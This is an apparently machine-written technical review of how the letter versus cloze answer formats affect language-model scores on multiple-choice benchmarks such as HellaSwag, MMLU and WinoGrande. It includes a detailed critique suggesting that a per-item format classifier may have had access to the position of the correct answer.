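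Models take more layers to settle on unusual labels. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to Q, Z, R and X only at layer 29. Qwen did the same and switched at layer 23 of 28. With the labels 1 to 4, the letters A to D never received a noticeable probability.

Another patching experiment changed the labels from letters to numbers but left the correct answer in the same position. Layer 29 was then the important one, rather than layer 24. OLMo may first select a position in the list and then look up its label. If so, going from position to label this late leaves few layers to correct a mistake, which could be why rare symbols lower some models' scores.

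Training continues to widen the gap between the right letter's score and the others' after the model has learned to rank the right letter first. At 100,000 steps, OLMo's base model usually ranked the letter for the right colour first, but the scores of the four letters were close together. By the end of training, at about 652,000 steps, the right letter had nearly all the probability. On HellaSwag and MMLU, the gaps between letters remained smaller and more variable, even when the finished model was right. A small change in the prompt can reverse a small gap, which fits the higher flip rates on hard benchmarks.

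### What these experiments leave open about HellaSwag

Difficulty alone explains errors on MMLU well, since strong models do even worse there with cloze, but it explains errors on HellaSwag poorly. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored about 82% on HellaSwag with cloze and 64% with letters, so with cloze it must have correctly answered at least about half of the items it got wrong with letters. Letter scores in *Mind the Gap* are also generally much lower on HellaSwag than on OpenBookQA, so models that can use letters on science questions still lose points when choosing continuations.

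Part of the difference may arise because the cloze format gives models an advantage on HellaSwag, where the correct endings are more fluent than the machine-written ones. Unclear prompts may also contribute, such as the one Lee and colleagues used, which had no instruction. With the prompt in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, which includes an instruction to select the best completion, adding solved examples made little difference to the accuracy of strong models. It may also be harder for models to connect a label with a long ending than with a short answer.

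Activation patching cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same layers produce the letter on HellaSwag and the colour task, so their location does not explain why one task is harder. The method also only works on items where the model answers both versions correctly, so it leaves out the errors. It shows at which layers the choice reaches the end of the prompt, but not how the model compared the four endings. A version of the colour task with sentence-length options would show whether longer options make labels harder to use.

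## Attempts to predict the better format from the question

If evaluators could tell from a question which format suits it, they would not need to test both. Researchers have suggested several properties of questions that might predict the better format, but each explains the results on only some benchmarks.

| Property | Proposed by | Expected effect | A case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
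| The item is an unfinished text | Gu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Borchmann | favours cloze | OpenBookQA has many unfinished sentences and favours letters |
| The answer depends on comparing the options | Robinson and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Borchmann | favours letters | WinoGrande is a choice between two names and favours cloze |
| The options are short | Robinson and colleagues | helps cloze | CommonsenseQA has short options and favours letters |
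| The options are long | Robinson and colleagues | hurts letters | StoryCloze has whole sentences as options and favours letters |
| The right answer has unexpected wording | Gu and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues | hurts cloze | CommonsenseQA has such answers, but its gap is small when the prompt includes examples |
| The text has odd spelling or spacing | Robinson and colleagues | hurts cloze | HellaSwag has many language errors and favours cloze |
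| The question is hard | Wiegreffe and colleagues | hurts letters | ARC-Challenge is harder than ARC-Easy and favours letters more |
| The model met similar tasks in one format during training | Lee and colleagues | favours that format | training on code alone made letters the better format for Codex |

### Unfinished texts

Gu and colleagues point out that in the cloze format, HellaSwag and WinoGrande require a model to continue a running text, which is exactly what developers train a base model to do. Lee and colleagues explain their results on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande in the same way.

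The Codex experiments by Robinson and colleagues include several less familiar datasets that test this idea. The table gives the accuracy on each, and the cloze score shown is the best of three.

| Dataset | Example item | Letter, zero-shot | Cloze, zero-shot | Letter, many examples | Cloze, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | a four-sentence story that needs a last sentence | 97.5 | 80.3 | 98.5 | 88.2 |
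| CODAH | "Two friends are looking at cakes in a bakery. They" | 76.0 | 56.8 | 91.9 | 73.6 |
| Fig-QA | "The chihuahua believes it is a wolf, meaning" | 84.7 | 79.6 | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| COPA | "The pond froze over for the winter so" | 89.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| RiddleSense | "This is an ancient suit that is not worn with a tie" | 67.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 91.3 |

StoryCloze is as clearly a continuation task as HellaSwag, yet switching from cloze to letters raised Codex's zero-shot score from 80.3% to 97.5%. The CODAH item is very similar to a HellaSwag item, and letters lead by 19 points on CODAH. COPA is less informative because its gaps probably amount to three or four answers. All its scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 items.

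StoryCloze and CODAH are weaker counterexamples than they look, because Robinson and colleagues made their cloze prompts by deleting the options from the letter prompts. The StoryCloze prompt still included the question of which sentence best completes the story and ended with "Answer:", and the CODAH prompt had "Answer:" in the middle of a sentence, so neither gave Codex a running text to continue. Gu and colleagues removed such words from their cloze prompts for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and Codex might have done better with cloze if Robinson and colleagues had done the same.

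This objection does not apply to Lee and colleagues' results on OpenBookQA. They put each answer directly after the question text, so an unfinished sentence and its answer read as one sentence. All of the 22 models they tested still scored higher with letters.

RiddleSense is an exception in the opposite direction, a question-answering dataset that favours cloze. Its items are hard to classify. The example is a complete statement, and the answer ("armor") neither continues it nor replies to a question. The size of the cloze advantage depends on the scoring method. In the zero-shot cloze format, Codex scored 79.8% with raw probabilities but 68.7% with per-token scores, only a point above its score with letters. With many examples, cloze was ahead of letters under all three scoring methods.

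The source of the wrong options may matter more than the form of the item. HellaSwag's clumsy machine-written endings raise cloze scores, but people wrote CODAH's wrong endings, which may not have the same effect. A continuation benchmark with two sets of wrong endings, one written by people and one by a model, would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the form.

### Comparing the options

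Some questions, such as those with "none of the above" as an option, clearly need the whole list of options, but it is hard to know how much of a benchmark's score gap between formats they cause.

Cosmos QA, where letters led by 44 points, illustrates the difficulty. Robinson and colleagues attribute the gap to the irregular spacing in its text, but the example they print also has "None of the above choices ." as its first option. Either property could have lowered the cloze score.

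CommonsenseQA seems to require comparing options more than most benchmarks do. In one item, James wants to buy farmland, and the options include the midwest, the countryside, farming areas and Illinois. The official answer is the midwest, but Codex chose farming areas. Codex's gap between formats on this benchmark was only 4.6 points with many examples, even though scoring each option alone should work badly when several fit. Seeing the list may not help on an item like this either, because it doesn't make clear which answer is best.

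The need to compare alternatives predicts an advantage for letters only when the question text leaves the alternatives out. WinoGrande, for example, requires a choice between two people or things, but both usually appear in the sentence, so the model can compare them without a list.

### Length and unexpected wording

Codex did better with cloze on four datasets, and Robinson and colleagues noticed that three of them (AG News, WinoGrande and RiddleSense) tend to have short answers, often a single word. They argue that length and wording distort cloze scores less when answers are short, so cloze behaves more like the letter format. This would explain why the two formats give similar scores, but not why cloze scored higher.

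CommonsenseQA and RiddleSense both test everyday knowledge with five short options. With many examples, letters score 4.6 points higher than cloze on CommonsenseQA but 7.4 points lower on RiddleSense, so short options are not enough to predict the better format.

For the fourth dataset, PIQA, Robinson and colleagues suggest that unusually long options may make it harder to match an answer to its letter. They also say that some PIQA items suit cloze well, such as one that begins "To clear snot out of your nose," and then gives the method. Long options don't always cause difficulty, though, since Codex answered 98.5% of StoryCloze items correctly by letter.

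As a predictor, unexpected wording has the same limits. Gu and colleagues chose PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA because their answers often contain words that a model is unlikely to produce. If such wording were the main cause of the gap between formats, PMI should remove most of it. For Llama 3 8B, the gap with PMI is 4 points on CommonsenseQA, but 21 on OpenBookQA and 22 on ARC-Challenge.

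### The corruption test

Irregular text is the only property that researchers have deliberately changed while keeping the questions the same. Robinson and colleagues tested Codex with random capitals and stray spaces on OpenBookQA, StoryCloze and RACE-m. Every prompt had three solved examples. The cloze columns show the best of the three scores for each version.

| Dataset | Cloze, original | Cloze, random capitals | Cloze, random spaces | Letter, original | Letter, random capitals | Letter, random spaces |
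|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 65.2 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| StoryCloze | 83.8 | 71.4 | 78.2 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| RACE-m | 66.4 | 57.0 | 63.2 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 89.0 |

Averaged over the three datasets and all three ways of scoring, random capitals lowered scores by 12.4 points in the cloze format and 1.3 points in the letter format. Random spaces lowered them by about 10 points in the cloze format and 0.5 points in the letter format.

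The test does not explain the gaps on the original datasets, where letters were already ahead by 14 to 23 points. It also damaged right and wrong options equally, while in real benchmarks the effect depends on which options have the errors. A stray capital in a correct answer, as in OpenBookQA's "a Tree", makes cloze less likely to select it. HellaSwag's errors help cloze because more of them are in the wrong endings. An evaluator would therefore need to know the right answers to predict the effect of irregular text.

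### Difficulty and training

Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the errors that strong models make with letters on HellaSwag and MMLU to the difficulty of the questions. But in two pairs of tests, scores fall more with cloze than with letters on the harder test, the opposite of what would happen if difficulty hurt letters in particular. From ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, Codex's score with many examples falls by 8.6 points with letters and 21.2 with cloze. From the middle-school part of RACE to the high-school part, the letter score falls from 90.3% to 86.2% and the cloze score from 71.7% to 55.2%.

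The ARC result may be partly due to the word co-occurrence program that helped select ARC-Challenge, which left few questions where the most familiar combination of words is the right answer. The pattern is weaker on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a human exam, where the gap is small because Codex does badly in both formats (47.3% with letters and 37.8% with cloze).

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model scores higher with whichever format appeared most often in its training data for similar tasks. They do not test this, which would require access to the training data. Codex is a partial counterexample. Its extra training reversed which format worked better on OpenBookQA and StoryCloze, but used only Python files, which are unlikely to contain many science questions or four-sentence stories in either format. Robinson and colleagues' simpler explanation is that code constantly uses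 names and numbers to refer to items in a list, so training on it teaches the skill that the letter format requires.

The prompt can also change which format scores higher. On HellaSwag, with no solved examples in the prompt, the Qwen 3 8B base model scored 29.2% with letters and 75.8% with cloze. With one solved example, it scored 84.5% with letters and 76.4% with cloze. The questions and the model were the same both times, so nothing in the questions alone could have predicted both results. A property of the questions can at most predict which benchmarks favour letters more than other benchmarks do.

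### A classifier that picks the format for each item

Lee and colleagues tested the idea by choosing a format for each item. They trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to classify each item as "letter" or "cloze", then ran the model being tested on that item in the chosen format, without solved examples.

To train the classifier, they needed items labelled with the better format. For one version, they wrote the labels themselves. They drew 200 training items at random from each of eight benchmarks and sorted them by grammar into seven types:

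| Type | Example | Assigned format |
|---|---|---|
| "Which" question | Which item is used for protection from chemical splashing? | letter |
| Question with short answers | What contains seeds? | letter |
| Question with full sentences as answers | How does ice change the shape of rocks? | letter |
| Instruction | Solve the equation: 3x + 5 = 14. | letter |
| Statement with an unclear "this" or similar word | This is most likely to be conserved: | letter |
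| Sentence with a blank | A/an ___ is reusable. | cloze |
| Unfinished sentence | We see a bottle of face wash. We | cloze |

In the table, an item gets the cloze format only if inserting an answer into its text makes a coherent statement. This rule combines two of the proposed properties, unfinished text and the need to compare options.

For the other version, the tested model's own results supplied the labels. Lee and colleagues ran the model on each training item in both formats and applied these rules:

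1. If both formats gave a wrong answer, they left the item out.
2. If only one format was right, they assigned that format, provided it also gave the right answer a higher probability than the other format did.
3. If both were right, they compared the lead of the first option over the second in each format. They assigned the format with the larger lead if the two leads differed by at least 0.2, and otherwise left the item out.

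For example, suppose both formats give the correct answer, the letter format gives its top two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, and cloze gives them 0.40 and 0.35. The top option leads by 0.50 in the letter format and 0.05 in cloze, so the label is "letter".

The next table shows the average change in accuracy across the 22 models, compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark. It also shows how many models matched or exceeded their accuracy with that single format. Lee and colleagues left Social IQa out of training to see whether the classifier would work on an unfamiliar benchmark.

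| Benchmark | Change, human labels | Models no worse | Change, model labels | Models no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −17.0 | 0 | +0.7 | 18 |
| MMLU | −7.9 | 0 | −1.2 | 3 |
| PIQA | −6.2 | 1 | +7.4 | 21 |
| ARC-Challenge | −3.5 | 1 | +0.3 | 20 |
| ARC-Easy | −1.4 | 1 | +0.4 | 21 |
| WinoGrande | −1.2 | 2 | +7.0 | 21 |
| HellaSwag | −0.3 | 11 | +5.7 | 21 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.3 | 4 | +0.7 | 21 |
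| Social IQa | +0.1 | 13 | +0.1 | 16 |

The human labels lowered scores on almost every benchmark, while the model labels raised them substantially on the three that favour cloze. Lee and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell which format suits an item, but that the models' own behaviour shows it. They also conclude that many HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande items do suit letters, and that evaluations with one fixed format underestimate the models. The first conclusion has better support than the other two.

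### Whether the classifier knew the answers

Lee and colleagues write that the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this means the position of the correct answer, and the classifier also received it during testing, the gains could arise without any real difference between items. A later passage describes the input only as the raw text of each item. The paper links no code that would show which input was used, so a leak of the answers is an inference from that phrase and the scores.

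The mechanism is easiest to see with two options. Suppose a model always answers A in the letter format and guesses at random in the cloze format. It scores 50% either way. Now suppose a selector knows the correct answer to every item. It sends the items whose answer is A to the letter format, which gets them all right, and the rest to cloze, which gets half of them right. The total is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%,

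although the model knows nothing.

Under the labelling rules, a classifier that sees the position of the correct answer can learn to predict the label without using the question. If a model always picks A when answering by letter, an item can be labelled "letter" only if its correct answer is at A. Every labelled item with its correct answer elsewhere is labelled "cloze".

More generally, if the letter format is right on a share *a* of items and cloze on a share *c*, and success in one format is unrelated to success in the other, the share that at least one of them gets right is

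a + (1 − a) × c.

A selector can reach this ceiling only if it identifies every item where one format succeeds and the other fails. The table compares the ceiling with Lee and colleagues' results for some models whose letter scores were close to chance.

| Benchmark | Model | Letter | Cloze | Ceiling | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
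| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen 3 8B | 25.9 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| PIQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| PIQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| PIQA | Qwen 3 8B | 49.6 | 78.5 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| WinoGrande | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5 | 59.0 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| WinoGrande | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| WinoGrande | Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.8 | 52.5 | 76.1 | 81.2 |

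On HellaSwag, 11 models scored below 27% with letters, and the classifier brought all of them to within about a point of the ceiling. Seven of the 11 had letter scores between 25.1% and 25.3%. Random guessing on 10,042 items would typically have spread seven scores over about a full point, so these models probably chose the same letter nearly every time. If so, their letter answers contained no information about the scene, and choosing the letter format for an item could help only if the correct ending happened to be at that letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier gained 5.1 of the 5.4 points available, so its choices must have reflected the position of the correct ending in nearly all the items where the format affected the result.

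The most striking gain was for Qwen 3 0.6B on WinoGrande. Lee and colleagues calculate that the classifier raised its score by 28.3 points, from 52.9% to 81.2%, although the model was near chance in both formats. The result is above the ceiling in the table, which is possible only if the model tended to answer different items correctly in the two formats. This could happen if it favoured the first name in one format and the second name in the other. Exact calculations are less reliable for WinoGrande than for the other two benchmarks, because the starting scores implied by the reported gains differ from the detailed results, by 5 points for one model.

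The classifier improved scores much less for a model that could use letters. The instruction-trained Mistral Small 24B scored 86.3% on HellaSwag with letters and 80.7% with cloze. With the classifier it reached only 87.2%, against a ceiling of 97.4% from the formula. The true ceiling is lower, since two formats that both work tend to succeed on the same easy items. Even so, the contrast is consistent with the classifier being better at detecting the position of the answer than which format suits the model.

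Lee and colleagues also trained one classifier on labels from a majority vote of three models and used it for all 22 models. On WinoGrande, four models scored lower with this classifier than in either format alone. The Qwen 3 0.6B base model scored 40.0% with it, compared with 50.7% for letters and 55.7% for cloze, where chance is 50%. Choosing formats at random would produce a score between the two, so a score below both means that the classifier systematically sent items to the format the model would get wrong. This would happen if the three voting models favoured A in the letter format and this model favoured B, because the classifier would send items with the answer A to the letter format, where this model would answer B.

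DeBERTaV3 could also have produced the gain without the index, by learning to solve some of the items itself. It reads the question and options, and it was trained on thousands of items from each of the three benchmarks that gained most. This explanation is especially plausible for HellaSwag, where style and length help reveal the correct ending. If so, DeBERTaV3's choice of format would pass its answer on to the tested model. The researchers would not have leaked the answers, but the gain would still measure DeBERTaV3's knowledge as well as the tested model's.

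To separate these explanations from a real preference, the researchers could remove the index from the input and present every item in all rotations of its options. A model that always answers A would then be right on exactly one rotation of each four-option item, so its bias could not make the letter format look better for some items than for others. If the classifier also had to choose one format for all rotations of an item, knowing the answer's position would no longer help it, and any remaining gain would be much stronger evidence of a real preference.

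On HellaSwag, a solved example also helps some models more than the classifier does. All six Qwen 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters scored higher with letters and one example than with the classifier and no example. The 14B base model, for instance, scored 89.9% with the example and 83.8% with the classifier.

### Why the failure of the human labels is more credible

The human labels depend only on an item's grammar, so seeing the position of the correct answer would not help a classifier predict them. A leak would also tend to raise scores, but the human labels lowered them.

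On OpenBookQA, letters scored 29.6 points higher than cloze on average, so sending about 57% of the items to cloze would produce the 17.0-point loss if those items were typical of the benchmark. The true share could be different, but the items that the classifier sent to cloze must have lost at least 17 points on average, even if it sent all of them. These items look the most like HellaSwag's, yet they clearly did better with letters. On HellaSwag itself, the same rules barely lowered scores, because nearly every item is an unfinished text and cloze was the better format for most models.

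Whether a question is an unfinished sentence therefore distinguishes some benchmarks from others, but it does not explain why the better format differs between them. If it did, cloze would also have worked better for the unfinished sentences in OpenBookQA.

The size of the loss depends on the scoring method, and on OpenBookQA it might have been 5 or 6 points smaller with PMI instead of per-token cloze scores. The classifier trained on human labels had 1,600 items, while the one trained on model labels could have had up to about 193,000. Lee and colleagues do not report how accurately the classifier reproduced the human labels on new items, although it should not need many examples to learn rules this simple.

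The Social IQa result offers little support for predicting the format on new benchmarks. Both versions changed the average score by less than 0.1 points, which is what a classifier would achieve by sending nearly every item to the better format, and neither found a useful number of items that did better in the other format.

### Measuring both formats

Testing both formats has become easier than predicting the better one. The LM Evaluation Harness has built-in prompt formats, and an evaluator can switch a task between letters, cloze and free answers by adding one word to the command, according to its documentation page *prompt formats*. The cloze run still takes more computing time.

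A different approach is to teach each model the format before testing it. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan argues that current tests of base models mix up knowledge with the ability to answer in the expected form. Erkan proposes briefly tuning a soft prompt for each model. This is a short series of learned numbers that the evaluator puts in front of the text, leaving the model itself unchanged. The method addresses the same problem that adding one solved example fixed for Qwen 3 on HellaSwag. But tuning on a benchmark's own training items could also teach a model the benchmark's hidden cues, so HellaSwag would need a control run without the passages.
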